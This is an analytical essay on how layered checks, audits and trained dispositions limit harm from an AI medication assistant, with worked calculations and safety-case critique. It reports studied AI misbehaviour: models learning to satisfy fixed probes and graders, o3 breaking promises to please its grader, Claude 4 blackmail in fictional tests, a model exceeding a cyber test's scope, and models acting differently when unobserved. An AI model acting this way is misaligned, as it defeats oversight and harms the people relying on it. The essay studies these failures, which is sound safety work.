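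Another commenter on the LessWrong summary argues that people will know AI research contains hidden errors and trust it less. The main harm would then be lost productivity, with millions of AI-written papers shifting opinion only as much as thousands of human ones. That seems plausible for research in general, but readers would still need to know how much to discount AI research, and a company eager to release its next model may discount it too little. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about experimental work, because much of it resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues' argument therefore seems stronger for the final decision to deploy than for individual experiments that other researchers can repeat.

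### Keeping the check informative

As with consistency probes, an operator can keep audits informative by not training on some of their results. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives the example of an imaginary developer whose training methods produce an aligned model, one that acts as intended, only 10 per cent of the time. The developer has a test that 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned models pass. If the developer trains models to pass it, and misaligned models can easily learn to do so, a model that passes still has only about a 10 per cent chance of being aligned.

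Now suppose the developer tests each model only after training and discards any that fail. Out of 100 attempts, nine aligned and nine misaligned models will pass, so a passing model has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. The developer will need five or six attempts on average to get a passing model. If only 1 per cent of attempts succeed and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, passing the test raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1 to just 2 per cent. A reader pointed out that the attempts may also succeed or fail together, in which case trying again achieves little.

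Reserving every check for measurement would waste information that could make the model safer. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that essay, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others when held back from it. The medication assistant's operator could train on most of the pharmacists' findings and hold back a random share for measurement. The held-back cases would show whether the assistant had only memorised the corrections.

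They would not reveal errors that these pharmacists always miss, so the operator also needs different auditors, such as kidney specialists. Suppose a second team could recognise half of the 640 harmful answers in the last column of the table. It would find harm in 0.32 per cent of answers, compared with the first team's 0.08 per cent, and the difference would show that the first team was missing harmful answers. But each team would need to audit about 5,400 answers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

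*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) provides some evidence that renewing a check helps. The researchers started with models that complied with harmful requests and used probes of the models' internal activity to train them. When the probes stayed fixed, the models soon learned to satisfy them while still complying. When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, harmful answers became much less common. One model, for example, answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas. A freshly trained probe could still detect harmfulness about as well as before.

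The updates kept the probes accurate as the model changed, but they reused the same labelled examples, so they could not train the probes to detect harms that the labels had missed. To detect those harms, an operator needs new expert judgements, which are expensive.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tests a way to get more out of each expert review. A cheap AI grader scores the model's work during training. At intervals, an expert writes detailed feedback on fresh examples, and the grader is retrained on it before training continues. The retraining matters because a model can learn to exploit a grader that never changes. On a task of planning safety experiments, training with the AI grader alone gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only 39 per cent of the improvement that full expert grading gave.

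With regular expert feedback, the method achieved the full improvement with a tenth as many expert judgements. On a story-writing task, the small model Qwen3-8B reached about 80 per cent of the full improvement with up to 20 times fewer judgements, and all of it with a third as many. The written reasons mattered, because a grader that learned only from the expert's scores stopped being useful within 200 training steps. In a related version of the method, choosing examples the grader was unsure about worked no better than choosing them at random.

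Stronger Claude models stood in for the experts, and the researchers ran each method only once or twice. Even the lighter version for Haiku used 3,000 expert judgements before training began, which would take a pharmacist about 1,500 hours at half an hour each. More fundamentally, the method teaches a model to satisfy the expert with fewer judgements, so if those judgements are systematically wrong, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, the model will learn the expert's mistakes too. Feedback given after the outcome is known can correct some of these mistakes, but only where the outcome is visible.

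### Retraining changes the disposition too

An audit that only measures harm gives the operator information about the assistant but doesn't change it. Training the assistant on the findings also changes how it tends to behave. If pharmacists audit 1,000 of 100,000 answers, nearly all the benefit of retraining has to come from better behaviour in the 99,000 cases they don't read. The audit and the trained behaviour are then no longer separate safeguards, because both depend on the same pharmacists' judgement.

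The assistant might learn to be careful or just learn what pharmacists look for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues devised a way to distinguish similar possibilities in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. One copy learned from invented documents that its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

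| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader much more closely, although its developers wanted something else. The result may not apply to released models, which do receive safety training. But Højmark and colleagues warn that correcting such a model may change only its beliefs about what the grader rewards. An assistant that had learned to satisfy pharmacists would give the same answers as a careful one wherever a pharmacist would notice a mistake. Its other answers could be quite different, and more audits by the same pharmacists would not reveal the difference.

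## How much harm remains when the checks are combined?

Each of the five checks misses some kinds of harm, so an operator would normally run several together. This helps more when the checks miss different harms. In the calculation below, three automatic checks and a random audit still leave about 393 of the medication assistant's 1,000 harmful answers, mostly of kinds that none of the automatic checks can catch.

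### Four causes against five checks

In the table, "catches" means the check can flag the particular answer before anyone acts on it. "Measures the rate" means the check can show how common the harm is but finds few of the individual cases.

| Cause | Resampling | Consistency probe | Cross-check | Random audit | Outcome monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Catches most | Catches some | Catches most | Measures the rate | Measures the rate, if the harm is recorded |
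| Stable mistake | Misses | Catches some | Catches it unless the other model shares it | Measures the rate, if experts recognise it | Measures the rate, if the harm is recorded |
| Systematic slant | Misses | Measures the rate, with paired tests | Measures the rate, unless the other model has the same slant | Measures the rate, if experts compare many answers | Usually misses |
| Deliberate concealment | Misses a lie that never changes | Misses a consistent lie | Catches some, unless the lie exploits the checker's mistakes | Measures the rate of what experts recognise | Measures the rate, if the harm is recorded |

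Slant is the only cause that no check catches case by case.

### The calculation

Suppose the 1,000 harmful answers consist of 400 unstable slips, 300 stable mistakes peculiar to this model, 200 mistakes that other models share, and 100 slanted recommendations. These numbers and the catch rates below are assumptions. Measured rates vary widely between models and tasks.

| Step | Slips | Own mistakes | Shared mistakes | Slants | Total left |
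|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Resampling catches 80% of slips | 80 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 680 |
| Probes catch 20% of own mistakes | 80 | 240 | 200 | 100 | 620 |
| A second model catches 70% of the remaining slips and own mistakes | 24 | 72 | 200 | 100 | 396 |

Shared mistakes and slants make up 300 of the 396, and those 300 would remain even if the three checks caught every slip and every mistake unique to the model. The calculation leaves out deliberate concealment, because a model that chose its lies to evade the checks could change the catch rates.

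The pharmacists then audit a random 1,000 of the month's 100,000 answers and recognise 80 per cent of the harmful ones they read. The audit therefore has a 0.8 per cent chance of finding each remaining harmful answer. Its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.992^396, or about 96 per cent, but its chance of finding at least one of the 100 slanted answers is only 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55 per cent. On average it finds about three harmful answers, which leaves 393.

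Even 55 per cent is generous, since a pharmacist has little reason to object to a single slanted answer. If pharmacists recognised only a tenth of slanted answers, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. Pharmacists may also struggle with the same cases as the models. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that in breast screening, lesions that radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI.

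The calculation also assumes that whoever receives a flag always handles it correctly. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates checks on payments in the main US food-assistance programme and assumes that reviewers correct 80 per cent of the real errors an AI flags. If pharmacists corrected 80 per cent of the 604 harmful answers that the three checks flag, and no check flagged an answer again after a pharmacist had dismissed it, 517 harmful answers would remain instead of 396.

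False alarms add up across checks too. If each check wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the 99,000 harmless answers, independently of the others, together they would flag about 14,100 harmless answers, or 23 for every harmful one flagged. At ten minutes each, reading all the flagged answers, harmful and harmless, would take about 2,450 hours a month, or the full-time work of about 15 pharmacists. If the checks tended to flag the same harmless answers, the total would be lower.

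### Which assumption matters most

The next table varies the number of slanted answers and the share of harmful answers that the auditors recognise. The other three groups grow or shrink in proportion to keep the total at 1,000.

| Slanted answers | Harm left if auditors recognise 20% | Harm left if they recognise 80% | Chance the audit finds any harm at 20% | Chance at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
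| 50 | 362 | 360 | 52% | 95% |
| 100 | 395 | 393 | 55% | 96% |
| 200 | 462 | 459 | 60% | 98% |
| 300 | 529 | 526 | 65% | 99% |

The remaining harm depends mainly on the number of slants. Raising that number from 50 to 300 adds about 167 harmful answers, while quadrupling the auditors' sensitivity removes only two or three. However, sensitivity largely determines whether the operator learns that harm is getting through.

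Chohlas-Wood found something similar for US food benefits. States have to pay part of the cost of these benefits if their payment errors reach 6 per cent of the total. Of the 27 states and districts that started at or above that level, AI flags alone brought 19 below it. An AI that reads the case file can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned, and reviewing its flags won't find that income either. The number brought below 6 per cent varied from 14 to 27 depending on which types of error the AI was assumed to detect, the largest change in any of the sensitivity tests.

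### Why multiplying the catch rates misleads

Used alone, resampling would leave 68 per cent of the harmful answers, the probes 94 per cent and the second model 51 per cent. If the checks were independent, the share left by all three would be the product:

0.68 × 0.94 × 0.51 ≈ 0.326

This predicts 326 harmful answers, 70 fewer than the true figure. The correct calculation uses each check's miss rate on the answers that the earlier checks missed:

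(680/1,000) × (620/680) × (396/620) = 0.396

Used alone, the second model catches 49 per cent of all harmful answers. But it catches only 36 per cent of the 620 that reach it after resampling, because resampling has already removed most of the slips.

Multiplying can also overestimate what remains. Resampling and the probes catch completely different errors, so together they leave 620, fewer than the 639 expected if they were independent. Resampling and the second model both catch slips, so together they leave 414, more than the predicted 347.

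Research on N-version programming explains why separate checks tend to miss the same cases. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) analysed how programs written separately come to fail together. Popov and Littlewood, in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, describe models that start from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two checks have the same chance m of missing a given harmful answer, and m varies from answer to answer. Even if the checks work independently on each answer, the share that both miss is

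(average of m)² + variance of m

For example, if m is 10 per cent for the easy half of the answers and 70 per cent for the hard half, both checks will miss 1 per cent of the easy half and 49 per cent of the hard half, or 25 per cent overall. Squaring the average m of 40 per cent gives only 16 per cent, and the 9-point difference is the variance of m.

Such dependence matters most when each check is very good. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, separately counts the chance that one common cause defeats two barriers at once. If two barriers fail independently, each 1 per cent of the time, both fail one time in 10,000. Adding a common cause that occurs one time in 1,000 makes joint failure 11 times as likely, and improving either barrier then barely helps.

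In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare seven alignment techniques and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes. They mostly analyze training and design methods, so they say little directly about checks on finished outputs.

### How dependent are real safeguards?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different safeguards missed the same dangerous action by an AI agent. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 per cent of such actions. Together they missed 5.2 per cent, compared with the 1.1 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Fixed rules paired with one AI judge missed 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected from independent errors, even though the rules alone missed slightly more than the judge they replaced.

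The experiment did not include an attacker who adapted to the safeguards, and the rules missed about half the dangerous actions in a field they were not written for. Still, it suggests that an operator gains more from adding a check that works differently than from adding another model that reads the same text. For the medication assistant, this check could be software that compares each dose with an official drug database. If the database is right, the software would catch doses based on a wrong limit that every model had learned.

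Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis*, built a system in which one model turns a question about patient records into a database query, fixed software checks test the result, and a model from another company reviews it. The system then accepts the answer, tries once to repair it, or withholds it. The researchers prove that if a software check reliably establishes some property, such as a correct denominator, the system will never accept an answer that lacks it. The proof doesn't cover clinical judgements that nobody has turned into a software check. The researchers call the reviewing model independent, but mean only that it runs separately and did not write the query. They have not yet measured how many errors get past the whole system.

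*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* provides a measure that lets us compare the invented example with real data. The measure is the reliability gained by combining several programs, divided by the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Both gains are relative to the average single program. The study covered 224 programming problems and twelve models. A majority vote of five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, a ratio of 0.44. The ratio fell below 0.3 when all the programs came from the same model.

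In the invented example, the three checks used alone leave an average of 710 harmful answers, so the ratio is

(710 − 396) / (710 − 326) ≈ 0.82

The ratio to the best single check, which leaves 510, is 0.62. Both figures are well above 0.44, so the assumptions in the example may be too optimistic. But the comparison is loose, because a majority vote needs most of the programs to be right, while any one of the three checks can raise an alarm.

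Checks that tend to fail together can still be useful. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* ran 48 AI-written programs on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Yet the average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority vote of three, and 68 per cent of the possible trios had no failures. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, similarly concludes that using diverse versions of conventional software clearly helps, but that it is hard to establish how reliable a particular system is.

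An operator can measure the combined miss rate instead of predicting it. If staff ran 500 answers known to be harmful through all three checks, they could estimate what share all three miss, to within about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell 39.6 per cent from 32.6. But the test answers would need the same mix of causes as the real harmful answers, and the operator would have to estimate that mix from audits.

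### Choosing what to pay for

A check's value to an operator is the harm it catches that the other checks would miss. In the example, dropping the second model would let through another 224 harmful answers, dropping resampling another 96, and dropping the probes another 18. Resampling catches 320 when it runs first, but the other checks would catch most of them. Yang found that extra rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent but did not improve any combination with three AI judges, because the judges already caught the same cases.

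Adding a second model helps most when the remaining mistakes are ones that other models would not make. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by the same model in a new session found 56. A repeat review raised the total to 64, whereas a review by GPT-5.4 raised it to 85, or 57 per cent. If the two models missed errors independently, the expected figure would be 64 per cent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the advantage may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using a different model. This was also one of the better pairings among the repeated runs, and a smaller outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

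Each additional model catches fewer new harmful answers than the one before. A third model with the same 70 per cent catch rate would find about 67 of the 96 remaining slips and own mistakes. If it also caught 50 of the 200 shared mistakes, the total would be 117. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless answers, pharmacists would spend up to 825 hours on its false alarms. At an assumed $60 an hour, that time would cost up to $49,500, or about $420 for each harmful answer caught. The model's running costs would probably be small by comparison.

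Operators can save money by calling the second model selectively. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) called it only when the original model's answers left doubt, which cut computation by up to 28 per cent and kept 95 per cent of the gain. But in the example, an operator who skipped the second model for every answer that resampling had passed would lose all 224 of its catches.

Expert audits are an expensive way to find individual harmful answers. Auditing 1,000 answers at half an hour each costs $30,000 and finds about three harmful ones, at roughly $9,500 each. Audits are worth more when finding one harmful answer leads to a fix that prevents others. Suppose all the models share a wrong dose limit that causes 50 of the harmful answers every month. The audit has a 33 per cent chance of finding at least one of these in a month and a 70 per cent chance within three months. Correcting the limit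 then prevents all 50 each month, including those that nobody would have audited.

Experts can also check errors flagged by an AI. Chohlas-Wood's simulation assumed that reviewers needed five minutes to check a flag and ten to search one part of a case themselves. They checked all the flags, then searched the riskiest unflagged cases. This brought 26 of the 27 states and districts below the penalty level. Searching without flags brought 25 below it and typically cost about seven times as much. The detection rates were also assumed, and nobody has yet shown that an AI can find such errors reliably.

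If the aim is to estimate the rate of harm, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share of answers to send to an expert when a cheap model judges all of them:

share = √((c/C) × E/(V − E))

Here c is the cost of the model's verdict, C is the cost of the expert's, E is the average squared gap between the two verdicts, and V is the variance of the expert's verdicts. With harm in 1 per cent of answers, V is 0.0099. A model that recognises 80 per cent of harm and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless answers has an E of about 0.003. If its verdicts cost a cent each and a pharmacist's cost $30, the best share of answers for the pharmacist to audit is 1.2 per cent. A budget of $30,000 then buys about 81,000 model verdicts and 970 audits, and the margin of error is 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.62 for 1,000 audits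 alone. If the model wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless answers, E would exceed V, and under the rule the whole budget would go to pharmacists' audits.

The best split between cheap and expensive labels depends on the purpose. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calculates that its study would have produced the most precise estimates by using expensive labels for about 17 per cent of outputs. The study used them for 5 per cent, which was still enough to rank systems with 94 per cent accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of using expensive labels throughout.

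An outcome study is worth paying for when experts can't recognise the harm by reading the answers but it shows up in patients' records. The study needs more patients as the other checks improve. If all 1,000 harmful answers caused an extra urgent visit, the operator would need about 3,800 patients in each group to detect the increase. If the other checks left 396 harmful answers, it would need about 21,500. If only one in five harmful answers caused a visit, those group sizes would be 80,600 and about 500,000, the second of which is ten months of the assistant's traffic. The operator would do better to track one specific outcome, such as internal bleeding, or to run the study before adding the other checks, if withholding them could be justified. Patients' outcomes usually don't reveal slants, so for those it is better to spend money on paired tests, which need only more answers from the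 model.

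## Does safety still depend on the model's dispositions?

In the worked example, the checks leave about 393 harmful answers a month. If no further check is worth adding, the operator can still reduce the harm by narrowing the assistant's job, limiting the damage a bad answer can do, or giving the job to people. If the operator does none of these, safety depends on the assistant's dispositions, because the harm can then fall only if the assistant gives fewer harmful answers. The evidence about dispositions is weakest in these cases.

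### The last-defence argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms escape every check the operator can afford.
2. Only the rate at which the model produces such harms limits how many get through.
3. The model's dispositions are therefore the last defence against them.

The safeguards miss some harms. Most of the harmful answers left in the example are slants and mistakes that other models share, which the automatic checks never catch. No check will reveal that a patient did slightly worse on one accepted drug than she would have on another.

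The claim that only the model's own rate limits the harm is much weaker. The harm that gets through is the product of four quantities:

residual harm = N × r × m × d

N is the number of tasks the operator gives the model, r is the share of those tasks in which it does harm, m is the share of harmful outputs that no check catches, and d is the average damage a missed output does. In the example, N is 100,000, r is 0.01 and m is 0.393, so the residual harm is 393d. Halving any of the four would halve it. In the argument, N, m and d are fixed, but the operator chooses N and has some control over m and d.

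Dispositions don't fully determine r either. An assistant that learned the wrong dose limit for a drug will give wrong doses even if it is careful, unless its carefulness includes looking limits up or admitting doubt. Better knowledge would also reduce these errors.

### What else can limit the harm?

An operator can lower m by limiting the assistant to tasks that someone can check. Suppose 60,000 of the month's questions are about doses that software can compare with a drug database, and 600 of the harmful answers are to these questions. If the software and the other checks together catch 95 per cent of those 600, 30 get through. But pharmacists would have to answer the other 40,000 questions, which at ten minutes each would take about 6,700 hours a month, the full-time work of about 41 pharmacists. The sorting can also go wrong, because a question about a common painkiller looks checkable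 even if the patient has a kidney disease that nobody has recorded.

Leaving a task to people reduces N, but people make mistakes too, and nobody checks most of their work either. In the earlier study of Kenyan clinics, clinicians made more diagnostic errors without the AI tool than with it, so withholding the tool would not have been the cautious choice. People do have the advantage of differing from one another. If one of 41 pharmacists favours a manufacturer, only that pharmacist's patients are affected, whereas a slant in the assistant affects everyone who asks it.

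The operator can reduce d by limiting the stakes, for example by letting the assistant advise only on drugs for which a wrong dose does little damage. This works only if the limits are real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a case in which they were not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, so the stakes were higher than a task on a simulated network would suggest. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

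The remaining alternative is to rely on the model's inability to cause harm. For deliberate harm, r is the chance that the model is able to do the harm multiplied by the chance that it does so if able. A model that can't carry out a complicated act of sabotage is safe from that kind of sabotage, whatever its dispositions.

At present, much of the case for safety from catastrophe rests on this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger that the company's models might pursue aims its developers did not intend. The company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to a cybersecurity blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then reviewed the assessment for the research organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.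 They thought the risk was probably low as of July, but credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training.

That protection will shrink as models improve, and the developer may not notice when it has gone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. According to the blogger's commentary, models score so close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests of this ability that the tests can't measure further progress. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its own assessment that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

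A model's lack of ability never offered much protection against ordinary bad advice. Recommending a plausible but wrong drug dose takes no special skill, and a less able assistant would do it more often.

A model's dispositions are therefore the last defence only once an operator has given it an important task that it could do badly and that nobody can check. Operators can choose not to assign such tasks, but that may be hard in AI safety research, where Bowkis and colleagues concluded that AI systems must do hard-to-judge work well the first time.

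### Where should the defences go?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. One of their examples is phishing. A phishing email might say that a project deadline is close and ask the recipient to click on a malicious link. With a harmless link, the same text would be an ordinary office email. The harm lies in the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails at all. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses can do better because they have access to the link.

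They also think misuse is much easier to detect afterwards than to prevent inside the model. An analyst reviewing an account may see hundreds of requests and may know about an attack that followed, information a model doesn't have when it decides whether to answer one request.

The medication assistant can lack context in the same way, such as when a patient doesn't mention kidney disease. But Narayanan and Kapoor restrict their argument mainly to misuse. They think it applies less strongly to accidents and some other failures, and they exclude overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they agree that studying models makes sense. This boundary is sensible because bad medical advice can go straight from the assistant to the patient, while a phishing attack has to go through a link that somebody else can inspect.

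Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. O'Keefe thinks blanket statements that exclude either kind are unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept exceptions. For example, they want models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, since that material is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

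Neither position includes an exact rule for where to put the defence against a new kind of harm. A reasonable one would be to put it wherever someone has the information that reveals the harm. The link reveals phishing, the patient's record reveals a dose that is dangerous in kidney disease, and a log of many answers reveals a slant. But nobody ever has the information to show that a particular patient would have done slightly better on another accepted drug, so an operator who lets the assistant choose between accepted drugs can rely only on its tendency to choose well.

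### Judging the process instead of the output

Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* deals with a similar problem in AI safety research. It distinguishes evaluating an output, such as a research paper, from evaluating the process that produced it, such as the AI system and its training. Most real evaluations combine the two. For example, a hospital hiring a doctor might read some of the doctor's case notes and also consider where the doctor trained and what former colleagues say.

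Evaluating an AI's outputs means having people examine the work, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Carlsmith is unsure how far such help can go. It seems hard, for example, to help the average online gig worker judge new research in string theory. Evaluating the process means studying how the system behaves in many tests, or examining its internal workings, to predict what it will do where people can't judge its outputs well.

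Carlsmith thinks behavioural tests can be extremely powerful for this purpose, even without much insight into the model's internals, as long as the AI isn't scheming. If it is, evaluators need higher standards because it may be trying to mislead them, and it might also hold back good research it could do. Carlsmith considers the possibility of getting safe, expert-level research from a scheming AI "quite scary", and expects it to require strong methods of evaluating outputs, which are missing when nobody can check the work.

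The essay therefore recommends starting with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. AI systems could do much of this research, including studies of how to detect scheming and how behaviour carries over from one kind of task to another. People could then use the results to decide how far to trust AI on largely conceptual questions, where they have little besides careful thought to judge the answers by. This is a better plan than refusing all AI help with such questions or trusting it immediately. But at some point people would still have to rely on AI work they can't check because they trust the work they have checked.

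### The circularity problem

Most evidence about a model's dispositions comes from tasks where people can check its behaviour. Operators want to use this evidence to predict its behaviour in tasks where they can't. That prediction assumes the model behaves the same way in both, which is what they need to find out.

Suppose the operator of the medication assistant thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it is careful everywhere and a 10 per cent chance that it is careful only where a mistake would show. Pharmacists then check 3,000 of its answers to questions with one clearly correct dose and find no harm. The operator can conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of harm in such answers is below 0.1 per cent. But either kind of assistant would have passed, so the odds that this one is careful everywhere are still 9 to 1, and checking another 30,000 answers of the same kind wouldn't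 change them.

Bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour. If the assistant gives harmful advice even where a mistake would show, the operator has little reason to expect better elsewhere. This supports the warning in the title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026). Inferring honesty on high-stakes tasks from honesty on low-stakes ones is much less reliable.

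Developers have already seen good behaviour fail to carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues explain that Anthropic taught the Claude 4 models good conduct almost entirely with examples of chats without software tools. That had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat, but the models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where they could act through tools. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the tests, and it almost never blackmailed. However, it still misbehaved much more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, in situations far from that training.

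Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, demonstrated the problem more directly. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on invented documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models trained on documents about different specifications could end up with different values even after identical alignment training. Since the examples in the alignment training did not determine how the models would behave elsewhere, seeing a model behave well on similar examples wouldn't show how it would behave elsewhere.

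### What would justify extending the evidence?

The operator needs tests that distinguish an assistant that is always careful from one that is careful only where its mistakes would show. It could use questions that seem uncheckable to the assistant but aren't. For example, the right advice might depend on a laboratory result that arrives a week later. The operator could then compare the rate of harm in these answers with the rate in answers to ordinary questions. If the true rates were 2 and 1 per cent, about 2,300 answers of each kind would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

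Suppose the test finds no difference. An assistant that was careful everywhere would produce this result 95 per cent of the time, and one that was twice as harmful when it seemed unobserved would produce it 20 per cent of the time. The odds that the assistant is careful everywhere therefore rise from 9:1 to about 43:1, an improvement that thousands more ordinary audits would not have achieved.

The comparison fails if the assistant can tell that the operator will eventually learn the answer. Anthropic says its own assessment has a similar weakness, because models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. The test also covers only questions whose answers the operator learns later, so it excludes those whose answers never become known.

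A developer can also build a record of how well good behaviour carries over to new kinds of task. The number of kinds tested matters more here than the number of answers. Suppose a model is trained to behave well in some kinds of task, and then behaves well in all ten kinds tested that were not in its training. By the formula used for audits, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the model would fail in fewer than 26 per cent of other kinds. With 25 successes out of 25, the limit is 11 per cent. Even these figures assume that the tested kinds are a random sample of all kinds, which they can't be, because they include only kinds that somebody could check.

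Knowing why a model behaves well would help the developer judge whether the same cause operates in unchecked tasks. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4's blackmail came largely from a gap in its training, after considering whether the training had accidentally rewarded it. In situations the training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. They used this explanation to decide what kind of training to add, but they admit that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

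Another approach is to deliberately train a model to have a bad disposition and see whether the usual assessment finds it. This measures the assessment's sensitivity, much as planted mistakes measure how often pharmacists catch errors. As with planted mistakes, the drawback is that researchers can plant only the dispositions they have thought of.

In its report, Anthropic argues that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely", based on the combined evidence from experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Two of these support only the weaker conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Combining them can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they are unlikely to be wrong together. Experience with earlier models presumably relied on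 assessments too, so if the assessments miss some kinds of misalignment, both that experience and the current assessment could be misleading.

In the report, the company rates catastrophic harm from known misalignment as "likely to be mitigated", but harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as only "somewhat likely" to be. By these ratings, its other safeguards are less dependable if it has misjudged the models' dispositions.

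### A criticism from safety engineering

This kind of argument is called a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have written safety cases for decades, for systems such as nuclear plants, oil platforms and aircraft, and they know some of the ways these arguments fail.

In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. An AI developer who argues from experience with earlier models risks the same mistake. The absence of past disasters is reassuring only if the same dangers were present before, and earlier models may have been harmless because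 they were less capable.

Safety engineers usually begin with the hazards. For the medication assistant, they would list the ways a patient could be harmed, including through errors by the software or the pharmacist and the patient's own misunderstanding. They would then ask what prevents each one. The assistant's carefulness would be one barrier among several, and they would want to know how often it fails. Anyone who begins a safety case by arguing that the model has good dispositions can easily neglect the other barriers.

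Nobody can yet give a trustworthy failure rate for this barrier. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not agreed on a way to measure how likely more powerful AI systems are to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether the models simply learned to game them during training.

People who write a safety case also tend to look for evidence that the system is safe, because that is what they set out to show. Outside reviewers can correct for this if they have enough access and independence. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions. METR had much wider access for its November review of the risks from automated research. Jurkovic and colleagues judged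 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their criticism also shows a benefit of safety cases, because reviewers could examine Anthropic's reasoning only once the company had written it down.

### How reliable are trained dispositions now?

Training can produce good behaviour that carries over to different situations. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which a model declined to misbehave in dilemmas like those in the test. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent of test cases. Training it to advise users on their own dilemmas worked far better. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. The model misbehaved in about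 1 per cent of test cases with this step and 19 per cent without it.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories in which AI characters behaved well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution persisted through later training by trial and error. These results are encouraging because the training differed from the tests in both form and subject.

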